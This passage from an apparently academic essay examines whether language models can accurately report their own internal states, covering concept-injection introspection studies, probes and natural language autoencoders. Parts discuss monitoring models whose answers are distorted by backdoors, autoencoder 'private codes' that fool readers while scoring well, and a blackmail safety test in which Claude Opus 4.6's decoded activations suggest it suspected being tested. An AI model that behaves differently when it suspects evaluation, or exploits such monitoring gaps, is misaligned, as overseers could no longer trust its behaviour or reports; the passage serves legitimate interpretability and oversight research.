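The mutual information between the injected concept and the choice is 0 if the two are independent. With nine equally likely concepts, it can be at most log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Under the accurate description, it was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, which is like narrowing nine possibilities down to about three.

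Accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the best prompt, the model identified programming 99.9 per cent of the time and death 89 per cent, but never cats or bread. Some of the high scores came from the model favouring certain answers. In the 1.05-bit condition, it identified programming correctly 99.7 per cent of the time, but it chose programming in 43 per cent of all trials. The researchers took these figures from probabilities at layer 62 of 64, not from the answers a user would see. Information about the concept was close to its peak at that layer and dropped in the last layers.

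These results seem to conflict with content-agnostic detection. Across the 24 prompts, those that helped the model detect injections also tended to help it identify the injected concept, with a correlation of 0.68. But in two larger models the correlation was only 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Even in the 32B model, the best prompt for identification left detection at chance. The model can therefore carry information about a concept even when it can't detect the injection.

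### Self-access or steering

The main dispute is about what the 1.66 bits show. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the effects of an injection may persist without the model recognising them. Traces of the programming vector might make "programming" the most attractive item on the list. Having to answer with a number doesn't prevent this, because the model can still give that item's number. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point and claim only that the model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own thoughts.

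One test is to apply the same injection but ask a question that isn't about the model's thoughts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in models that process images as well as text. Gemma-3-27B named the injected concept more often when the question was about its thoughts than under steering alone. It detected and named the concept, without reporting it as visible in the image, in 34.7 per cent of trials. It reported an injection in only three of 972 trials without one. This is some evidence that, in one model, asking about thoughts gives access to content that steering alone doesn't provide.

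Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, detected 61 per cent of concept injections but named only 3.3 per cent of the concepts, fewer than the 8.7 per cent it named under steering alone. It detected just 9 per cent of injections in random directions, so its detections depended on whether the vector represented a concept, even though it rarely named the concept. Content-agnostic detection therefore seems to describe some models well, but not all.

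Singh and colleagues question whether models detect injections specifically. They added trials with a prompt saying the model was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. When the only choices were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B classified some of these prompts as injections. When given a third choice for manipulated text, the models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated text from injections. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

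### How a network can report where but not what

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this problem by keeping the text fixed and asking the model where a concept had been injected. They injected it at one of ten marked positions in the prompt, or not at all. They scored only the first word or symbol of the answer, so the answer couldn't draw on the model's earlier output. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters identified the correct position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials with an injection, on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions. But the Llama model also reported a position in more than a third of the trials with no injection.

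The researchers traced these reports to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in a text. A group of 32 "gate heads" mainly affects whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer mainly affect which position it reports. To separate their roles, the researchers copied the gate heads' output from a trial with an injection at one position and the router heads' output from a trial with an injection at another. The model named the position from the router heads' trial in 38 to 40 per cent of cases and the position from the gate heads' trial in 3 to 5 per cent.

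This supports the idea that noticing a change and describing it are separate steps. It doesn't show how a model identifies the concept, since the task didn't require it to, but it does help explain why some concepts are easier to detect. For concepts that the models located more accurately, the injections made only slightly larger changes in the gate heads. The bigger difference was in how well those changes matched what the heads respond to.

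Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered part of the network while a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, then asked whether anything had changed. The models scored 0.5007 at telling altered from unaltered runs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet in the two models where Ferrara tried it, a simple classifier detected the alteration from the activations with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy, so a model may fail to report a state even when information about it is easy to find in its activations. The models in the two studies are similar in size, so size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The methods also differed. Zou and colleagues chose the layer, strength and concepts that worked best, and Ferrara also altered other parts of the network.

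### Reports that an outsider could predict

In most conversations, nobody injects anything into a model's activations, which depend on the text it reads. An outsider with the same text may therefore be able to predict the correct report, as Singh and colleagues showed for the conflict between Paris and Rome.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues. The experiment gave a model sentences about everyday conduct, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and asked it to predict the labels of new sentences. In one version, the labels largely matched whether the conduct was wrong, so the model could appear to introspect by simply judging the conduct. When Singh and colleagues used activation-based labels that didn't match any moral difference, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. In another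 version, classifiers given only the words did about as well as the models.

The objection needs careful wording. Let *t* be the text, *h* the activations and *y* the correct report. Singh and colleagues ask that *t* carry little information about *y* and that *h* carry a lot. Taken literally, this is impossible in ordinary use, because *t* determines *h* and *h* determines *y*, so

*I*(*t*; *y*) = *I*(*h*; *y*).

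The condition must concern what a simple classifier can extract from the text. Concept injection avoids the difficulty because the researcher changes the internal state *h* while the text *t* stays the same. It is especially useful for testing belief reports, where the name in the question could otherwise reveal the answer.

### Ratings that depend on the wrong state

A report can depend on an internal state without revealing which state it is. *Don't Ask* tested this by asking eight models, in 100 conversations each, to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9. The researchers compared these ratings with measurements from probes trained to detect each state in the models' activations.

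Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings depend on the activations. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32, and picking one of the four probes at random would match 8. A model's rating of its own state was also closely related to its rating of the user's. Neither of these last two results is what we would expect from a specific report. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were no better at matching ratings to their own probes.

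The ratings were also much more closely related to the activations after the question than before it. Asking the question changed the probe readings a lot, and a question about the length of the last answer changed them just as much. This parallels Gertler's point that asking about a belief can create one. An experimenter who wants to know which mode of presentation a model was using should measure it before asking, since the question may replace it. The models in this study had no chance to reason before answering, so longer reports might be more specific.

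### How much detail these reports keep

The table places the results on the scale from "some state is present" to exact wording.

| Study | What the reports reveal | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrara | Nothing about whether there was a change | None |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Usually only that something is unusual | Some state is present |
| Zou and colleagues | That there was a change, and where | Some state is present |
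| *Don't Ask* | A number that depends on several states | Some state is present |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Which of nine unrelated concepts fits best | Topic |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* | The name of the concept, in some trials with one model | Topic |

A model needs to detect only the topic of a thought to choose among nine unrelated concepts. If it could tell only that the thought had something to do with computers, it would choose "programming" over "death" and "bread". Naming the exact concept is more impressive, but a name such as "bread" still doesn't attribute any property to bread.

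An injected concept, such as bread, is not a belief because it can't be true or false. A model could represent bread while believing, doubting or imagining something about it. Lindsey leaves open whether the method would work for whole propositions. So even perfect scores in these experiments wouldn't show that models report their beliefs accurately. Poor scores may not show that models report them inaccurately, since models never encounter injections in normal use.

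### Injecting two names for one person

Nobody seems to have published an injection experiment with co-referring terms. Lindsey's list of famous people includes Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali but not Samuel Clemens or Cassius Clay. An experimenter could start with eight vectors, one for each name of four characters who have two well-known identities: Superman and Clark Kent, Batman and Bruce Wayne, Spider-Man and Peter Parker, and Mr Hyde and Dr Jekyll.

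The experimenter must first check that the two vectors for a person differ in more than wording. As a rough model, suppose that each vector is a sum of three parts, *p* for the person, *m* for the mode of presentation and *w* for the wording. Then the difference between the two is

*v*(Superman) − *v*(Clark Kent) = [*m*(Superman) − *m*(Clark Kent)] + [*w*(Superman) − *w*(Clark Kent)].

Activations may not divide up so neatly, but the equation shows what to control. Averaging over different spellings and scripts for each name should reduce *w*. Comparing synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" would show how large a difference wording alone produces. If the difference between "Superman" and "Clark Kent" were no larger than that, there would be no evidence that the model has separate modes of presentation to report.

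A second check would be to inject each vector while the model writes a story about a stranger, with instructions not to use either name. If the Superman vector leads to capes and rescues and the Clark Kent vector leads to deadlines and glasses, the vectors differ in more than the names. An activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, could provide further evidence.

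The main test would adapt the method of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. The experimenter injects one of the eight vectors, removes it, and asks the model to choose from a shuffled list of eight descriptions without names, such as "a reporter who hides his strength". Let *C* be the injected identity, *P* the person and *D* the description the model chooses. Since *C* determines *P*, the information divides exactly into two parts:

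*I*(*C*; *D*) = *I*(*P*; *D*) + *I*(*C*; *D* | *P*).

The first part, at most 2 bits, measures how well the reports identify the person. The second, at most 1 bit, measures how well they distinguish that person's two identities. Reports that keep only referents would score up to 2 bits on the first part and 0 on the second. If a model always chose the right person and chose the right identity 90 per cent of the time, the second part would be about 0.53 bits. The published experiment with nine concepts can't measure the second part, because no two of its concepts refer to the same thing.

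Two controls would be essential. The first repeats the injection but asks the model to pick any description it likes. If the injected name affected this choice as much as it affected the model's report, steering would explain the effect. The second injects plain topics, such as newspapers or capes. If injecting "newspapers" led the model to choose the reporter as often as injecting "Clark Kent" did, the reports might keep a topic rather than a way of thinking about a particular man.

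Lindsey's experiment with unintended words suggests another version that doesn't require the model to describe anything. The experimenter would inject one of four vectors, then make the model say "Clark Kent" and ask whether it meant to say that.

| Earlier injection | Checks mode of presentation | Checks referent only | Checks only for an unusual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark Kent | Usually accepts the word | Usually accepts | Same rate for all four |
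| Superman | Rarely accepts | Usually accepts | Same rate for all four |
| Lex Luthor | Rarely accepts | Rarely accepts | Same rate for all four |
| Bread | Rarely accepts | Rarely accepts | Same rate for all four |

If the model rejected "Clark Kent" after the Superman injection, it might still have been checking for the exact name. Making it say "the reporter with the secret" instead would help rule that out.

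To test something closer to a belief, the experimenter would have to inject a claim. One possible vector is the difference between a model's activations for "Clark Kent can fly" and "Clark Kent cannot fly". The experimenter would need to show that injecting it changes the model's first-order answers and bets about Clark Kent, not just its tendency to talk about flying. If it did so without changing the corresponding answers about Superman, the model would have a belief tied to one identity. The experimenter could then ask the model what it believes about the man and see which identity it mentions.

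## Checking reports against text decoded from activations

An experimenter who injects a concept into a model knows what a correct report should mention. Nobody knows this for the beliefs a model picked up in training, so to check a report of one, we need a second description of the same state that doesn't come from asking the model.

The ideal source would be what Chalmers calls thought logging, which would take the computational facts about an AI system and list its propositional attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes that are active or important. Existing methods produce parts of such a log.

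### The sentence in the log

Chalmers takes the format of the entries from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined working out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. Each entry gives a sentence and records how strongly Karl believes the proposition it expresses, and when. The sentence can be in our language or Karl's, and Lewis wanted the content expressed in both.

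The choice matters if Karl is Lois. Suppose we write, in our language, that she believes the proposition expressed by "Clark Kent can fly". Salmon and Stalnaker would accept this entry, and Frege would reject it. A log could therefore be correct by its own standard and still contain a sentence that Lois would deny. We could prevent this by allowing only sentences that she would accept, or by replacing names with descriptions, as Chalmers suggests replacing "water" with "the clear liquid around here" to capture narrow content. Either way, we decide how much detail the log will keep before we examine Lois.

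*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used probes to read the state of small imaginary worlds, such as a row of beakers, from a language model's activations. To test for a proposition, the researchers wrote it as an English sentence, like "the second beaker has 3 green", and encoded that sentence with a language model. "The beaker on the left has 3 green" might describe the same fact but would have a different encoding. If the probe gave a different result, the cause could be the wording rather than the state they were probing.

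### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead assemble propositions from parts. They want to find out what a model has understood from a text even when bias or a hidden backdoor makes its answer unfaithful, which is close to what we need for checking reports. As Chalmers describes the method, one probe finds names in the activations, such as Greg, and another finds countries, such as Italy. A third matches names to countries, using the fact that when a model connects two things, their vectors share values in a part of the activation space called the binding subspace. The output is a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

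Whether these probes could separate two names for Greg depends partly on how we train them. Suppose Greg and Mr Ellis are the same man, and a text reveals that Greg lives in Italy and that Mr Ellis is a nurse. A probe trained with one label per name would produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and WorksAs(Mr Ellis, nurse), while a probe trained with one label per person would list both facts under the same label. Both probes could be accurate, because activations can carry information about the name and about the person. Separate entries would not be surprising, since both names are in the text.

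If the model treats Greg and Mr Ellis as one man, it may connect Mr Ellis with Italy even though no sentence mentions them together. An experimenter could test this by running the binding probe on a text that states that Greg is Mr Ellis and on one that doesn't, and checking whether LivesIn(Mr Ellis, Italy) appears only for the first. If it appeared for neither, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might work out such consequences only when a question requires them.

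### Natural language autoencoders

Probes can only find what a researcher has trained them to look for. A natural language autoencoder writes its own descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation, *h*, in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a short text about it.
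2. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces a vector, *ĥ*.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer, and adjusts the reconstructor, to bring *ĥ* close to *h*.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains why the reward is indirect. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can grade the text for accuracy. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. If *h̄* is the average activation,

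score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. A high score doesn't require readable English, so they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its initial style.

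Decoded text can be as specific as a single word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in king − man + woman = queen. In four models, the decoded text named the target word 80 to 87 per cent of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. It almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

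Simpler decoders that produce one token (a word or word fragment) at a time have more trouble with names that have several parts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a decoder that finds "black" when the model is representing a black hole. Such a decoder might likewise find only "Clark". The paper's method proposes whole phrases and scores each against the activation. The better version of this method ranked the right phrase in the top ten for 54.5 per cent of prompts. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the rate was at least 80 per cent in every model. This is encouraging for a test of two known names, since the experimenter can supply both.

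But decoded text often gets details wrong. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded activations from a passage on Korean historical records, the text correctly mentioned the Joseon dynasty but also named a source that wasn't in the passage. They found that broad themes were right more often than specifics, so names in decoded text warrant particular caution. They recommend trusting claims that recur at several positions.

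### Identifying a state without describing it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the score doesn't show whether a description is true. They imagine a text that first describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, we could delete the second without lowering the score. We could also replace the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

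Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, have some evidence that the wording of decoded text can matter to what the model does. They took a decoded text suggesting that a model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", changed it to suggest "mouse", and reconstructed a vector from each version. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the decoded text made the model more likely to give an odd number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the wording can matter but point out that the evidence came from watching the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the second experiment shows a belief about reward, because the same change could affect a representation of the instructions.

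Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version of the point. Let *V* be the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and σ any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as swapping "Superman" and "Clark Kent" wherever they occur. If we apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes and have the reconstructor undo it first, then

*R*(σ⁻¹(σ(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*)).

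Every score stays the same, but a human reader now gets the wrong name each time. This resembles Putnam's permutation of referents, and the reply is similar. The initial training on English summaries and the penalty for drifting make a wholesale swap unlikely, but they don't rule out smaller departures from ordinary English.

### False wording that improves the score

Dingeto found such departures in small models trained on 120,000 stories (*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, July 2026). Each story filled the same slots (a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending), so Dingeto knew which claims were true. For each claim in a decoded text, he swapped in a false alternative and measured how far the reconstruction score fell. This score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match.

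In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The decoded text scored 0.94 but described her at a market with a mirror, about to paint.

| Word in the decoded text | True? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
| paint | No | 0.14 |

The reconstruction depended on the three false words and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" couldn't have been a garbled report of the activity, because the model hadn't reached that part of the story. Dingeto calls such wording a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor trained without the verbalizer's texts, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims still affected it, so the new reconstructor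 wasn't simply worse.

Private codes seem less important in the larger autoencoders that Anthropic released. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly. Denamganaï tested two of the released autoencoders and found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

The Qwen autoencoder has a different weakness. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in its texts, one at a time, and only 2.1 per cent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses content that is present. Still, masking all the content words lowered the average score from 0.84 to 0.04, so the score apparently depended mostly on the general subject of the text. Separate probes suggested that many of the specific facts weren't in the activation.

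Denamganaï tested how much readers can learn about a conversation from text decoded from activations. The study used 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma, each with a true summary and false ones that changed one or two details. Scores run from 0 for a reader given shuffled evidence to 100 per cent for a perfect ranking. For Qwen, readers scored 58 to 74 per cent at matching decoded texts to the right conversation. A language model scored 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma at picking the true summary over the false ones. The model scored 92 to 100 per cent when it read the conversation itself. Two summaries that differ only in which of a man's names they use would be at least as hard to tell apart.

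### The parallel with reference, and its limit

Šekrst and Geld compare their distinction between picking out an activation and describing it to Frege's distinction between reference and sense. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps to explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Picking out an activation without describing it is roughly like referring to Superman without saying how Lois thinks of him.

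The parallel is only rough. Lois makes no mistake when she thinks of the man as a reporter, whereas a description of an activation can be false. Her belief is also about a man, while the decoded text is about a vector. If a model's activations for "Superman" and "Clark Kent" differ, a text that identifies the vector precisely enough will preserve the difference, even if it misdescribes both states. In Dingeto's example, someone who had learned the code might recover facts from "market" that an ordinary reader would miss. The text can therefore preserve a distinction without describing it accurately, as a model does when it always swaps the two names.

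Current scores don't guarantee that much precision. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the activations under two names, and suppose the verbalizer writes the same text for both. The reconstructor can then do no better than the midpoint, which gives each an error of

‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖² / 4.

If ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖² were 0.4 times the average squared distance from *h̄*, this error would be 0.1 times that distance. The score on these two activations would then be 0.9, higher than the overall score Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported, even though the text did not distinguish them at all. An experimenter should therefore test more directly whether the text decoded from *h*₁ produces a vector closer to *h*₁ than to *h*₂.

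### Text from the prompt or from the verbalizer

Even accurate decoded text may reveal nothing about the model's beliefs, because the verbalizer may have recovered the prompt from the activation and described that. For example, if we decode "Pelé" from an activation taken on a question about Pelé, we may have learned only what the question was about. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this with earlier verbalizers. On one group of tasks, a language model that saw only the input text did at least as well as the verbalizers. On another group, the researchers used a separate model to turn the activations back into input text, then answered the questions from that text. This did as well as the verbalizer on half the tasks.

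The best evidence that decoded text does more than restate the prompt comes from *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026). The study used copies of four models, with each copy trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The copies received identical prompts containing none of the words. The decoded text contained a copy's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. Because the prompts were the same, the difference must have come from the models.

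A verbalizer may also add details that the activation doesn't encode. It starts as a copy of the model under study, so it has already learned the same facts. Given an activation that encodes only "Clark Kent", it could add that he can fly because it learned this in training. The secret-word experiment also suggests a way around this problem, since its verbalizers had no training on the altered copies. An experimenter can teach a model new facts and decode its activations with a verbalizer that has never learned them.

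### Comparing decoded text, answers and reports

The study closest to the comparison we need examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. In one safety test, the model learned that an engineer called Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the text decoded from its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such signs more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking how artificial a prompt looks would give the same pattern without being a belief about testing. The study also compared the decoded text with what the model volunteered, so it doesn't show whether the model would have denied the suspicion if asked.

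A fuller check would use co-referring pairs and put the question to the model directly. Suppose we train a model on the stories about the courier and the violinist, and mention only in the courier's that she speaks Greek. We then take three measurements under each name:

1. Decoded text: give the model a neutral sentence, such as "The courier sat down", and record whether the text decoded from its activations mentions Greek.
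2. First-order answer: ask "Does the courier speak Greek?"
3. Belief report: ask "Do you believe that the courier speaks Greek?"

Each measurement needs its own session. The experimenter should decode activations from the neutral sentence because *Don't Ask* found that asking about a state can change it. The neutral sentence doesn't mention Greek, so restating it can't produce the right answer. A second copy of the model, taught that the courier speaks Danish, would show whether the decoded text changes with what the model has learned. The experimenter should also run an identity check and include synonyms, as in the substitution test.

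If all three measurements differ between the names, the reports probably keep the distinction, although a model that follows Byrne's rule would give the same result. If none differs, the model may have connected the names or may never have learned the fact. Results where only some of the measurements differ are more informative.

| Decoded text | First-order answers | Belief reports | Most likely explanation |
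|---|---|---|---|
| Differs | Differ | Same | Reporting loses a difference that the model has |
| Differs | Same | Differ | The reports keep a difference that yes-or-no answers are too crude to show |
| Differs | Same | Same | The states differ at first, but the model connects the names when it answers |
| Same | Differ | Differ | The decoder misses the difference |
| Same | Differ | Same | The decoder misses a difference that the reports also lose, or recall failed in the answers |
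| Same | Same | Differ | The reports echo the wording of the question |

The three patterns in which the decoded text stays the same are weaker evidence, because decoders miss so much. In the secret-word experiment, the lowest rate for the right word was 12 per cent. At that rate, an experimenter would have to decode about 24 independent positions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But at the 2.8 per cent rate for wrong words, there would also be a 49 per cent chance of seeing a given wrong word in those positions. Comparing how often "Greek" appears under each name is therefore better than recording only whether it appears. A single fact may well be harder to detect than a secret that a model's training was designed around.

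The first row of the table needs the most careful check because it describes reports that keep only the referent. "Greek" in the decoded text might only be an association with the courier. The experimenter could change "Greek" to "Danish" in the text, reconstruct activations from both versions and add the difference to the model's activations while it reads about the courier, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rabbit and the mouse. If the model then answered that the courier speaks Danish, the state would affect what it says about the world. If its belief reports still ignored which name was in the question, there would be much stronger evidence that reporting had lost the distinction.
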